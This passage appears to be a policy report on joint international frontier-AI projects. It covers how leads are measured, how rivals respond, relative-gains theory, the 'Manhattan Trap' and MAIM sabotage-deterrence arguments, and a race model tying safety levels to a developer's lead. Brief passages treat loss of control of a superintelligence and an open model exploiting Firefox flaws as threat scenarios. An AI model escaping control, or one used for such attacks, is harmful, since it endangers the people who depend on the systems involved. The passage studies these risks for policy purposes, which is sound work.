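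### How analysts measure a lead

Compute is the easiest input to count, but a country's share of it is a better guide to how many experiments and users the country can support than to how good its best model is. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, put the American share of the AI compute installed since 2022 at 72% and the Chinese share at about 10%, and estimate that the amount of new capacity doubles every nine months. At that rate, a country with a seventh of another's compute is a little over two years behind in compute. The best Chinese models, however, trail the American ones by months. Chinese developers learn from American research and products, and American companies use many of their chips to serve customers.

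Test scores measure the models directly. The Epoch Capabilities Index, which Epoch AI maintains, combines many tests into one scale. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 on it when it came out on 9 November 2026. The previous record, by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, was 169. The best score has been rising by about 14 points a year, so Anthropic's lead should have been

(174 − 169) / 14 ≈ 0.36 years, or about four months.

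Eight days later OpenAI published its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), and Epoch found that GPT-6.2 Astra was roughly level with Fable 5.2. Hong's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* names the two models joint leaders of the index. The four-month estimate assumed that OpenAI would start from 169 and improve at the average rate, but OpenAI must have almost finished a better model by the time Anthropic set its record.

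Long leads have become rare. According to Epoch AI, GPT-4 led for roughly a year after its release in March 2023, and the next longest lead, by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months.

The scores are also imprecise. Epoch gives Claude Fable 5 a score of 161, with a confidence interval from 158 to 169. That interval spans eleven points, which is more than nine months of progress at the usual rate. Comparisons between two models are more reliable than the width of the interval suggests, presumably because much of the uncertainty affects both models in the same way. Bogaart and colleagues put the probability that GPT-6 Astra is more capable than Claude Fable 5.1 at 99%, although their scores differ by only three points.

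Which model leads can also depend on the test. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Jaeho Lee found that OpenAI's model set a record in mathematics but trailed Fable 5.1 by three points in software engineering. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) tested newer models on 206 difficult tasks from fields such as chip design and finance. GPT-6.2 Astra came first with 19.3% and Fable 5.2 second with 16.4%, but Artificial Analysis (2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra second on its own index. Kan and colleagues add that both models scored lower because their safeguards block some work on biology and cybersecurity. A partner with access to a less restricted version would therefore have a more capable model than the public scores suggest.

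### How far behind are open models?

Estimates for open models vary even more. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured the lag of the best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, by finding when a publicly available closed model first matched its general-ability score. The lag was 64 days when Kimi's weights were released on 4 November and 93 days by 3 December. It grew by a day each day because the best open score did not rise.

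Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that open models trail closed ones by six to seven months in cybersecurity. The best open model for cybersecurity in October was GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai. It scored 160, which placed it between closed models from March and April, while the best closed models had reached 171. The two estimates are compatible because they cover different abilities and Kimi K3.1 Pro was not yet available in October.

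Four other estimates show the range. Epoch AI averaged the gap in general ability over 2026. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran its own cybersecurity tests for *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compares the length of the tasks each kind of model can complete. *How far behind are open models?* separates tests with public questions from tests with secret ones.

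| What the estimate covers | Lag of open models | Source |
|---|---|---|
| General ability, December 2026 | 3 months | Raschka |
| General ability, average since January 2026 | 4 months | Epoch AI |
| Length of tasks | 4.4 months | Mozilla |
| Cybersecurity, GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months | Mantell and Stewart |
| Cybersecurity, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4–7 months | AISI |
| Tests with public questions | 4–6 months | *How far behind are open models?* |
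| Tests with secret questions | 8–10 months | *How far behind are open models?* |

The larger gap on secret questions suggests that some developers tune their models to well-known tests, so public scores may flatter the followers.

Most of these figures measure how long ago the leader had the follower's present ability, which can differ from the time the follower needs to reach the leader's present ability. In Mozilla's data, closed models can handle tasks 1.74 times as long as open models can. The task length doubles every 5.5 months for closed models and every 3.9 months for open ones. Closed models therefore had the open models' present ability 4.4 months ago, but open models would need only about 3.1 months to reach the closed models' present ability.

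Epoch's average gap of four months corresponds to 8 points on its index. At the usual rate of 14 points a year, the frontier would take almost seven months to gain 8 points, so it has probably moved faster in 2026. If it gained 8 points every four months, Anthropic's five-point lead in November equaled two and a half months of progress instead of four.

Governments and investors act on the perceived lead, which may differ from any of these numbers. In July, Shen (2026) reported in *Why China’s open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety* that analysts thought the model could narrow the gap with the United States within "weeks". Raschka puts Kimi K3 95 days behind at release. Outsiders can compare only public models, while the leading companies have stronger unreleased ones. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) also find in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*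 that the abilities most useful for AI research are becoming harder to measure. Members of a joint project could examine its unreleased models, so they would know the real lead better than outsiders, who might see only a list of members and a budget.

### More inputs, with diminishing returns

A joint project has more compute than any of its members had alone, but its lead grows more slowly than its compute. If every developer's compute doubles every nine months, two developers with equal compute can pool it to reach a level that each would have reached alone nine months later. With n equal partners, the lead is 9 × log₂(n) months.

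| Equal partners | Head start in compute | Added by the last partner |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9 months | 9 months |
| 3 | 14 months | 5 months |
| 4 | 18 months | 4 months |
| 10 | 30 months | 1.4 months |

Other inputs overlap even more. Every serious developer has already collected most of the public internet, so combining those collections adds little. Researchers can stop repeating each other's experiments, but someone has to coordinate their work. Some useful data comes only from customers. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) suggests that closed laboratories could gain an advantage by training directly on user feedback. A joint laboratory that left products to its members, as the Oxford memo proposes, would need them to share that feedback.

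A nine-month head start in compute is also worth less than nine months in capability. China is about 26 months behind the United States by compute share, but its models are only three to seven months behind. At that ratio, the nine months gained by doubling a developer's compute would be worth about 1 to 2.5 months in capability. The true value at the frontier is probably higher, because Chinese developers can learn from the leaders, whereas a merged leader would have nobody to learn from. American compute is also divided among several companies, so no single company has the sevenfold lead over all of China that the 26-month figure is based on. Two companies would lose even a full nine-month gain if they spent a year choosing research topics, as the members of Japan's VLSI project did.

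### Know-how moves to the weaker partner

Pooling can increase a group's lead over outsiders while reducing its strongest member's lead over its partners. In an invented example, developer A is 12 months ahead of an outsider, C, and developer B is 7 months ahead of C. A and B then share everything, and their combined compute moves them two months further ahead than A was. Both are now 14 months ahead of C, but A has lost its five-month lead over B.

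| | Before pooling | After pooling |
|---|---|---|
| A's lead over B | 5 months | 0 |
| A's lead over C | 12 months | 14 months |
| B's lead over C | 7 months | 14 months |

Sharing development with B leaves A better off if A worries mainly about C, and worse off if it worries mainly about B. A also can't reverse the exchange, because B keeps what its researchers have learned even if the project ends. After the United States stopped sharing atomic research, Britain used what its researchers had learned to build its own bomb.

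The size of this effect depends on what the partners share. If A shares only access to its model, it keeps its lead as a developer. Sharing a copy of the weights removes that lead until A trains a better model, and sharing know-how can remove it for longer.

Training models to reason through a problem before answering may be a recent example of know-how spreading more slowly between separate companies. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* points out that OpenAI's progress on Epoch's index roughly doubled in speed in 2024, while Anthropic's did so only in late 2025, and suggests that the same training method reached Anthropic later. If so, and if the method raised progress from about 7 points a year to 14, a one-year delay set Anthropic back about 7 points, or six months of progress at the faster rate. In a joint laboratory, OpenAI would have given up that advantage immediately. But many people instead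 attribute Anthropic's acceleration to AI agents that help with its programming, in which case OpenAI had no such secret to share.

### Which country does a joint lead belong to?

Epoch's data lists each model under the country of its developer. That works for OpenAI or Moonshot, the Beijing company behind Kimi, but it would be much less informative for a laboratory owned by ten governments, because each country's advantage would depend on what it actually held.

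| What a country has | What it can do |
|---|---|
| Shares in the project | Vote and receive income |
| The data centre | Regulate it, or cut off its power |
| A copy of the weights | Run the current model on its own computers |
| Experienced staff | Help to build the next model, alone if necessary |
| Early access | Use a new model before other countries |

Ten countries, including the United States, might own equal shares in a laboratory whose only data centre is in Texas and whose staff are mostly American. If the project broke up, the United States would have nearly everything needed to continue. The other nine would be in a stronger position if they had copies of the weights and their own researchers in the laboratory, even with smaller shares.

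The location of chips can mislead in the same way. Epoch's 72% is the share of compute that has gone to the United States, regardless of who owns or rents it. If a European company trains a model in an American data centre, the compute it uses counts towards the American share, even if the company takes the finished weights back to Europe.

Early access lasts only days or weeks, so it is easy to overlook. Mantell and Stewart report that Google released Gemini 4 Argon to partners on 30 September 2026 and to the public on 13 October. That 13-day lead was longer than the eight days for which Anthropic held its November record alone. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement also describes a release to a limited set of organisations first. A bank or a military agency could use early access to find and repair weaknesses in its software before attackers had the same model.

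### The dispute over relative gains

If joint development helps the weaker partner more, the leader might refuse even though both would gain. Political scientists have argued about this since the 1980s. Liberal theorists such as Robert Keohane held that states can cooperate when each expects to benefit and institutions discourage cheating. Joseph Grieco (1988), in *Anarchy and the Limits of Cooperation*, replied that states also consider who will benefit more, because today's partner may use its gains against them later.

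Grieco expressed the idea as

U = V − k(W − V),

where U is how much a state values the deal, V is its own gain, W is its partner's gain and k is how much it cares about the difference. If a leader gains 40 and its partner gains 60, the leader's U is 40 − 20k. This falls below zero when k exceeds 2, so the leader then prefers no deal. Grieco expected k to be higher when the partner is an old adversary, when security is at stake, and when a state could turn gains in one field into power in another. Frontier AI meets the last condition unusually well, since the same model can help with both business and war.

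Under Grieco's formula, cooperation is possible even when k is large. A leader with a k of 4 would reject the split of 40 and 60, but if the partner paid it 5, the split would be 45 and 55 and the leader's U would be 45 − (4 × 10) = 5. If two states share a total gain of 100 and have the same k, each needs at least 100k / (1 + 2k). With a k of 2, both accept any division between 40–60 and 60–40. With a k of 10, each needs at least 47.6, which leaves very little room to bargain, but both would still accept an even split. This assumes that the partners can divide the gains precisely, which they can do with money but not with know-how, because neither can calculate its value in advance.

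Duncan Snidal (1991), in *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation*, argued that worries about relative gains weaken quickly as the number of states grows. As a simplified example, suppose a third state stays out of the deal and gains nothing, and the leader compares its gain with the average gain of the other two. That average is 30, so the leader's U is 40 − k(30 − 40), or 40 + 10k. The leader now wants the deal at every value of k, because it falls behind its partner but gains more on the outsider. It could still refuse if more than two-thirds of its concern is about the partner. Snidal accepted that relative gains can matter a great deal between two rivals of similar strength.

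Robert Powell (1991), in *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory*, objected to treating k as a fixed preference. In his model, states care only about their own welfare, but a state that gains more from a deal may be able to profit by attacking the other. If an attacker would lose enough by fighting, nobody expects an attack and the states cooperate. Suppose a leader gains 40 from a deal, and its partner could use its larger gain to do 500 of damage. The leader should refuse if the chance of such an attack is 10%, which makes the expected loss 50, and accept if it is 1%, which makes the expected loss 5.

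AI may change that calculation by making some attacks cheaper. Bogaart and colleagues describe an experiment in which GLM-5.3 broke into six versions of the Firefox web browser for about $1,000 each, working from security fixes that had not yet reached users. GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind the frontier in cybersecurity, so a country may not need to be ahead, or even level, to do serious damage. If cheap attacks became common, leaders would, by Powell's argument, have more reason to worry about what they share, even with partners they would never expect to fight in a conventional war.

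### A US-led project and a middle-power project

A project that combined the compute of the United States and the other six G7 countries would benefit those six far more than the United States. On the Oxford memo's figures, American compute would increase by about 7%, worth less than one month of growth. If the other six each had the same amount of compute, each would gain access to about 88 times its own, the equivalent of nearly five years of growth. Under Grieco's formula, with gains of 0.9 and 58 months, the United States would refuse if k exceeded about 0.02. This calculation greatly overstates the problem, because no ally would receive all of that compute and months of growth are a crude measure of benefit. But the imbalance explains why the United States would expect allies to contribute something else, such as money, researchers or secure supplies of chipmaking equipment.

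Snidal's argument implies that the US-led project is more likely if Washington compares itself mainly with China, because sharing know-how with Japan or Britain would then do little to weaken the US position unless the know-how also reached Chinese developers. It also implies that a project including China is less likely, because Snidal thought relative gains mattered most between two leading rivals, and the United States and China are close to that case.

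Powell's argument also supports sharing with allies, since an American government has little reason to fear an attack by Canada or Japan. However, the export-control directive of June 2026 treated citizens of allied countries the same as citizens of rival ones. The directive may have been a hurried response to a security report, but a government that carefully distinguished allies from rivals would have exempted close allies. American companies would object to sharing for commercial rather than military reasons. OpenAI fears losing customers to Anthropic, and a joint project would leave both companies with the same know-how.

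A middle-power project would start with more equal partners. If the six G7 countries other than the United States had equal amounts of compute and combined them, each would gain the equivalent of 23 months of compute growth. k has no effect when gains are equal, and Snidal's and Powell's arguments apply well to several democracies that do not expect to fight each other. The remaining disputes would be about industry. France, for instance, could lose an advantage over Germany by sharing Mistral's methods. The others could compensate France with a larger share of the income or by placing the laboratory there, though hosting it would also give France more control over the result.

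A middle-power project might therefore be easier to agree on, but it would probably change the order of the leading developers less. Its members can already download a model three months behind the frontier. If their joint model trailed by four months, they would have spent billions on a model weaker than one they could get for free, although they would also have trained people who could build the next joint model.

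## How do rivals left outside respond to a joint project?

Countries outside a joint project respond to the lead they think its members have, because they cannot see the real one. They can ask to join, form a rival group, speed up their own work, steal the members' models, give away models of their own, or threaten sabotage. No joint project had come near the frontier by December 2026, so the evidence comes from older arms races and from disputes over access to American AI.

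### How outsiders judge a lead

Outsiders learn about a joint project mainly from its announcements. Members have reason to make these sound impressive, because they want to attract researchers and investors and justify the expense to voters. Most of the €30 billion the EU announced for its gigafactories, for instance, was private money that nobody had firmly promised when bidding opened. A foreign analyst who took the figure at face value might expect far more computing power than Europe will get.

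Chip purchases are harder to exaggerate, because suppliers report their sales and satellites can photograph data centres. But purchases measure compute rather than capability, and even a long head start in compute may produce a capability lead of only a few months.

A joint project's membership list can also lead rivals to overestimate it. Ten governments may spend less on a laboratory than one American company does, but rivals may judge the project by the combined size of the ten economies. Japan's chip consortium alarmed American producers, even though one of them said it could match the consortium's budget alone.

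Rivals can't reliably judge a project's progress from its secrecy. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British physicists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, and he warned Stalin that they must be working on a bomb. He was right, but a project may also keep quiet because it is behind schedule. Officials who have to guess usually fear underestimating a rival more than overestimating it. If they see an 80% chance of a three-month lead and a 20% chance of a 24-month lead, the expected lead is about seven months, but a defence ministry that prepares for the worst will plan for 24.

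Leaders can add to the error by boasting. In a clip that opens Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI race*, President Trump says, "We are leading China by a lot." The measured gap is only months, so Chinese officials who believed Trump would be more alarmed than the evidence warrants.

### The missile gap

In the late 1950s many American officials believed that the Soviet Union was about to overtake the United States in long-range missiles. The 1957 Sputnik launch had shown that Soviet rockets were powerful enough for such missiles, and Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that a single factory made 250 missiles a year. American spy planes had photographed only part of the Soviet Union. In February 1960 US intelligence predicted that the Soviets would have 140 to 200 missiles on launchers by mid-1961, and John F. Kennedy campaigned for president that year on closing the "missile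 gap".

Satellite photographs then showed that the gap did not exist. In September 1961 a new intelligence estimate put the Soviet force at 10 to 25 launchers, but the true number was probably about four. The United States already had several dozen.

The United States still deployed 1,000 Minuteman missiles after correcting its estimate, though rivalry between the armed services and domestic politics also contributed to that decision. Khrushchev's boasts had helped provoke a build-up that left the Soviet Union further behind. In 1962 he sent shorter-range missiles to Cuba, partly to make up for its shortage of long-range missiles.

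Satellites could settle that dispute because launch sites are visible from above. They can also find a large data centre, but they cannot show how capable the model inside it is, so a mistaken belief about a rival's AI could last longer.

### The security dilemma

A security dilemma arises when the steps one state takes to protect itself make other states feel less safe. The other states respond in kind, and all may end up less secure, even if none wanted a conflict. The political scientist Robert Jervis argued in 1978 that the problem is worst when attacking is easier than defending and when states cannot tell each other's defensive preparations from offensive ones.

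AI meets the second condition poorly. A group of middle powers might build a frontier model so that no foreign supplier can switch off the systems in their hospitals, but the same model could find weaknesses in Chinese or American software. The group cannot easily prove that it won't use the model this way, and a later government might reverse any commitment not to.

Rendall and colleagues add that states cannot count AI as they count planes or missiles, and that tests of its abilities are imprecise. Both governments in a confrontation may therefore expect to win. A secret cyberattack could make this worse, because a state might enter a crisis without knowing that its opponent had already broken into its systems.

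If three American companies merged their frontier AI work, they would stop racing one another, but China would still face a competitor, one larger developer instead of three smaller ones. Chinese officials might find the merged project easier to monitor and negotiate with. They might also see it as preparation for a military programme, especially if the US government ran it.

### What an outsider can do

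The best response for an outsider depends on how far behind it thinks it is and on what it has to offer.

| Response | Most attractive when | Main drawback for the outsider |
|---|---|---|
| Joining | It has chips, money or researchers that the members need | It may have to accept their terms |
| Forming a rival bloc | Other countries are also excluded and it can lead them | Its partners may bring little technical strength |
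| Speeding up | It is close behind and believes it can win | It may provoke the members to speed up too |
| Stealing weights | Security is weak and it has the chips to run the model | It gets one model, which soon loses value |
| Offering free models | It has a good model and wants to reduce the members' influence | It gives up revenue and helps its competitors |
| Threatening sabotage | The members' lead looks large and permanent | It risks retaliation |

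A joint project's design affects whether rivals try to steal from it or sabotage it. Each additional member brings more staff and computing centres for spies to target. Klaus Fuchs, who passed bomb designs to Moscow, joined the Manhattan Project as part of the British mission. Keeping everything at one guarded site would make theft harder but would also give saboteurs a single target.

An outsider can also combine responses. When a Chinese company publishes a strong model, a Western joint project becomes less valuable to countries deciding whether to join, while China's other developers keep working on better models. But a developer may publish its model simply to win users, so free models are weak evidence that a government is responding to a rival.

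### The Manhattan Trap

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that the usual reasons for racing to superintelligence also give a rival reason to attack. Superintelligence here means an AI system that vastly exceeds human performance at nearly all mental work. They do not try to show that the beliefs behind a race are true, only that they undermine the case for racing. The argument has five steps:

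1. Supporters of a race believe that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage. For this to be true, it would have to arrive as a sudden leap, since rivals could keep up with gradual progress, and it would have to defeat nuclear deterrence.
2. Supporters also assume that governments understand this and put their own survival first. Otherwise there would be no race to win.
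3. A rival that shares these beliefs must regard the leader's project as a threat to its existence. It might prefer a limited attack on data centres or chip factories, with some risk of nuclear retaliation, to permanent defeat.
4. The leader cannot escape through better security. If spies can steal its research, rivals keep pace and the lead disappears. If they cannot, rivals have more reason to attack.
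5. The leader would be safe from attack only if rivals were unaware of the danger, if it could hide the project, or if rivals expected to win themselves. Unawareness contradicts the second step, a project of that size would be hard to hide, and rivals would expect to win only in a close race, which would leave no time for safety work.

Katzke and Futerman conclude that the United States and China face a "trust dilemma". Each prefers that both hold back, but would rather race than hold back alone. Katzke and Futerman illustrate this with the payoffs below, with the United States' payoff listed first in each pair.

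| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| United States holds back | 10, 10 | 0, 2 |
| United States races | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

The paper prints the two mixed outcomes in the reverse order, which would make holding back the best choice whatever China did. Its text shows that the order here is the intended one.

If the United States thinks China will hold back with probability p, its expected payoff is 10p from holding back and 2p + (1 − p) = 1 + p from racing. Holding back is better when p is above 1/9, or about 11%. This is why Katzke and Futerman think verification could work even if it is far from perfect.

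The result depends heavily on the payoff from racing alone, which Katzke and Futerman set at 2. With a payoff of 9, the United States would need to be more than 50% confident that China would hold back. With a payoff of 12, it would race even if it were certain of this, a situation known as a prisoner's dilemma. People who favour a race generally believe that the winner could control its system and would use its power well, so they would choose a high number. Katzke and Futerman choose a low one because they think a race could also lead to war, loss of control or the end of democracy in the winning country. The model cannot settle this disagreement because each side would build its own beliefs into the payoffs.

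In another example, the United States estimates a 10% chance of losing control of a superintelligence if it builds one, and a 20% chance that China will build one if it doesn't. It considers the two outcomes equally bad, so it builds. If inspections reduced the chance of China building one to below 10%, the United States would decide not to build.

Whether inspectors could do this is less certain than the paper suggests. Katzke and Futerman cite arms control research to argue that agreements work best when the technology is easy to tell apart from civilian technology and not yet part of ordinary life. They accept that AI in general fails this test but think a superintelligence project would pass, because it would need enormous data centres. Companies, however, already build enormous data centres to serve customers, and the same chips can run a chatbot or train its successor. Inspectors would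 therefore have to see what the computers were doing, which would expose commercial and military secrets. Katzke and Futerman also acknowledge that inspection would become harder if developers could spread training over many sites or needed much less compute.

### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang suggest that the threat of attack could create stability. Hendrycks directs the American non-profit Center for AI Safety, Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Wang ran the data company Scale AI at the time. They describe a system called mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, named after the mutual assured destruction that deters nuclear powers from attacking each other. Under MAIM, no state tries to dominate the world through AI, because each expects that its rivals would disable the project before it succeeded.

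The attacks that Hendrycks and his co-authors propose range from mild to severe. A rival would start by spying on the project. It could then secretly interfere with training, through hackers or employees, and later openly attack power supplies and cooling systems. Bombing data centres would be the last resort. They want governments to explain these steps to one another in advance, build data centres away from cities, and allow enough transparency that nobody attacks a harmless project.

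Rivals would have serious difficulty detecting a decisive advance in AI. Nuclear deterrence relies on a clear signal, such as a missile launch, whereas such an advance might come from a new algorithm running in an existing data centre. Rivals would have to decide which training run was the dangerous one, although analysts disagree even about which public model is best. A developer that feared sabotage would also hide its work, so threatening sabotage could make detection harder. However, a frontier laboratory has many employees and suppliers, any of whom might reveal its work, and a rival doesn't need certainty to make a threat.

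Sabotage might also achieve little. The Stuxnet computer worm, widely attributed to the United States and Israel, damaged about a thousand centrifuges in Iran around 2009–2010, but Iran replaced them and continued enriching uranium. An AI developer can store copies of its model weights in several places and rent other computers if it loses a data centre. Destroying enough computing capacity to stop a large American or Chinese developer would require a much bigger attack.

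Sabotage could escalate into a wider conflict. A government might regard a cyberattack on a power station as an act of war, and it might blame a rival for a training run that failed by accident. If a joint project's computers are in several countries, a saboteur has to attack more sites, and an attack on a data centre in Poland could draw in the rest of NATO. This should deter limited attacks, but it would make any that happened more dangerous.

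### Would China attack, and is it racing?

Rendall and colleagues take the risk of preventive war seriously but give reasons to doubt it would happen. Policymakers are likely to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until they see evidence of it. A first strike might not eliminate the other side's programme. The United States and China both have nuclear weapons, and it is hard to imagine either starting a war over activity that looks harmless.

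They think an attack would be more likely if one side's AI were visibly and rapidly improving itself. The United States risked nuclear war over Cuba in 1962, so states do sometimes take such risks. An AI race could also make the existing dispute over Taiwan more dangerous, since China claims the island and a large share of the world's advanced chips comes from there. Even an unjustified fear of a first strike could make governments quicker to act in a crisis.

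These doubts weaken the third step of *The Manhattan Trap*, because leaders who dismiss superintelligence will not attack to prevent it. But its second step implies that such leaders are not racing to build it either. The dangerous period would begin when one government became convinced, and that government might then have little time to verify what its rival was doing.

Rendall and colleagues also question whether there is a race yet. They see neither the secrecy nor the controls on technology that marked the nuclear arms race, and they find that China is not obviously talking or acting, at least in public, as if it wants to reach superintelligence first. The US government has allowed some exports of powerful Nvidia chips to China. They cite the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who attributes the story of such a race almost entirely to people and organisations associated with the United States,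 some of whom may believe it while others exaggerate. As with the missile gap, Americans could provoke the competition they fear. But public behaviour is limited evidence of China's plans, since a state that wanted to win by surprise would also avoid talking about it.

### What governments did in 2026

The Trump administration's export-control directive of 12 June cut allies off from two Anthropic models, and they responded by asking to regain access. Several delegations proposed access for "trusted partners", which could be countries or companies, to US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick at a G7 summit dinner three days later, according to *G7 leaders discuss ‘trusted partners’ access to cutting-edge US AI models* (2026), a Reuters report carried by Arab News. European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen told leaders and technology executives on 17 June that shared access was in the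 "mutual interest" of both sides, as The National's *G7 pitches trusted partnership to AI chiefs* (2026) reported.

The allies got no public commitment at the summit. In its *Leaders' statement for a more balanced durable resilient growth* (2026), the G7 asked finance ministers to study AI's risks and cyber experts to share more information, but it did not mention trusted partners. The United States later ran a "trusted partner" programme that gave companies early access to advanced models. Its membership rules were unclear, as the title of The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* suggests. In October, Conner noted in *The Many Open Questions* (2026) that the administration had still not published its framework for AI models, so it was uncertain whether companies could share the models with foreign governments.

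China presented itself as the open alternative. Its foreign minister, Wang Yi, invited all countries to join a global AI cooperation organisation on the day the G7 summit ended. *China pitches free AI for the developing world* (Stan, 2026) contrasted the cheap or free models that China offers with the American restrictions. On 16 July, 29 countries signed the agreement to create the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), with headquarters in Shanghai. The founders include Russia, Pakistan, Indonesia and Kazakhstan, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). A month later WAICO had 38 members, according to ChinaTechNews' *China’s AI alliance keeps growing, just as Washington tells countries to choose* (2026).

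Premier Li Qiang proposed WAICO in 2025, and Xinhua's *AI not owned by major countries, still less dominated by contest* (2026) shows a Chinese spokesperson promoting it a week before the June directive. WAICO was therefore not a response to the directive, though it looks like a rival bloc and the directive may have made it more attractive. WAICO's stated aims are cooperation and governance, not training a shared model, so it is not a joint development project.

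The American reaction to WAICO was more hostile. In August the State Department was preparing to tell countries that they would be excluded from a US-led AI coalition if they also joined China's, according to AsiaOne's *US to tell partners they must pick sides in AI race* (2026), which was based on a draft letter seen by Reuters. The letter was meant for 35 countries that had signed an American statement on AI. Kazakhstan had joined both WAICO and Pax Silica, an American initiative to secure advanced AI supply chains, according to ChinaTechNews' *US Issues Ultimatum to Countries in AI Race* (2026).

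Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Lin Jian replied that China "firmly opposes taking sides and camp-based confrontation", according to Xinhua's *China opposes camp-based confrontation on AI* (2026). Qi and Yin's *US AI take-sides push risks tech split* (2026), in the state-run Global Times, went further and called the American demand a "futile geopolitical gamble". China's openness may have limits, since Beijing was also considering restrictions on foreign access to Chinese models. People's Daily's *China welcomes more countries to explore pathways for AI capacity-building cooperation* (2026) reported that in late October China was still inviting more countries to join WAICO. The next month, the United States and eight partners agreed to protect AI technologies and supply chains from risks involving China, according to EconoTimes' *United States Joins Eight Partners in AI Safeguard Accord*.

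Excluded allies therefore tried to join, China led a group of its own, and at least one smaller country joined both sides. These cases concerned access, rules and supplies, so they are only indirect evidence of how rivals would respond to joint development. A country that reacts mildly to losing access to a chatbot might react very differently to a project it thought could disarm it. EFAI, the European laboratory, is not yet a better test, because it was only three days old on 5 December and is unlikely to look like a military threat.

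### Should a joint project include China?

The best case for including China is that excluding it leaves the project's strongest competitor outside it. China's best models are only months behind, so a project without China could gain a lead but probably not a secure one. Chinese members would also know how far the project had advanced, so they would be less likely to imagine a decisive American lead and prepare for the worst. If Katzke and Futerman are right that both countries prefer mutual restraint, a shared project would let each check that the other was keeping its promise. And if Rendall and colleagues are right that China is not yet racing, an early invitation could prevent a race that would be hard to stop later.

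One argument for excluding China is that know-how cannot be taken back. Chinese researchers could use what they learned in a separate military project at home, and inspectors might not find it. Another is that the United States would give up its lead over its main rival. Negotiations would also be slow. Rivals are building ITER together, but it is nearly two decades late, and the Baruch Plan failed because neither side would give up its protection first.

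Some supporters of exclusion also believe a lead makes AI safer. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that the United States could use part of a large lead for safety work and then negotiate international rules from a position of strength. Rendall and colleagues object that this plan assumes China would neither attack before the United States succeeded nor refuse its terms afterwards. It also assumes that the American government would choose to use its lead for safety.

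Countries could cooperate with China on narrower work instead. Rendall and colleagues recommend bringing Chinese experts into existing AI safety forums and sharing methods for controlling AI, because no country benefits if a rival loses control of its system. The United States gave the Soviet Union information about locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons for the same reason. Such exchanges would be easier to agree on than a shared model, though some research that makes AI easier to control also makes it more useful, including to an army.

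There may be some room for such talks. Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) describes a more pragmatic approach to AI after Trump's state visit to China in May. But the American draft letter came only three months later.

Whether to include China also depends on the project's purpose. A project meant to monopolize frontier AI makes little sense without China, the strongest outsider, which could keep building its own. A laboratory that only adds one more developer can succeed without China. Inviting China would also be risky for middle powers, because they need American chips and Washington has considered excluding countries from its coalition for much less than sharing a frontier model with Beijing.

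## Does merging competitors make AI development safer?

Merging the leading AI developers would probably reduce the pressure on them to skip safety work, but merging the developers just behind them could increase it. These conclusions come mainly from race models, mathematical models in which competitors give up some safety for a better chance of finishing first. Opponents of a single project worry about how it would use its power and whether it could keep its secrets, and most race models leave out both questions.

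### A model of racing teams

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability between 0 and µ and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety. The team with the highest score builds the AI, which works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

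A team's payoff is 1 if it wins safely and 0 if anyone causes a disaster. If a rival wins safely, the payoff is 1 − e, where e (enmity) measures how much the team dislikes a rival's safe win. With e = 0, the team doesn't care who builds the AI as long as it's safe, and with e = 1, a rival's safe win is as bad for the team as a disaster.

Suppose that there are two teams, that each knows the other's capability, and that the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the follower has two options:

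- It can let the leader win, which gives the follower an expected payoff of (1 − e)s.
- It can overtake the leader by choosing a safety level just below s − Δ, which gives it almost s − Δ.

The follower lets the leader win as long as (1 − e)s is at least s − Δ, which simplifies to s ≤ Δ/e. The leader wants to be as safe as it can without losing, so it chooses s = Δ/e, or s = 1 if Δ/e is above 1.

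With a lead of 0.3 and enmity of 0.5, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.6, so the risk of disaster is 40%. If it chose 0.8 instead, the follower could overtake it with a safety level just below 0.5. The follower's payoff would then be almost 0.5, compared with 0.4 if it let the leader win, and the leader's payoff would fall from 0.6 to about 0.25. The follower therefore makes the race more dangerous even though it loses.

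### The effect of a merger depends on who merges

If the two teams merge, the merged team has no rival and chooses complete safety. With three teams, the result depends on which ones merge. Armstrong and colleagues treat mergers only as a way to reduce enmity or the number of teams. They do not model teams that pool their capabilities, so the examples below are inferences from their rule that the leader's safety depends on its lead over the second-ranked team. Teams A, B and C start with capabilities of 1.0, 0.7 and 0.6, and enmity is 0.5.

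| Merger | Merged team's capability | Leader's lead | Leader's safety | Disaster risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.3 | 0.6 | 40% |
| A and B, no gain from pooling | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 20% |
| A and B, small gain | 1.1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% |
| B and C, moderate gain | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 80% |
| B and C, very large gain | 1.3 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 40% |
| All three | Any | No rival | 1 | 0% |

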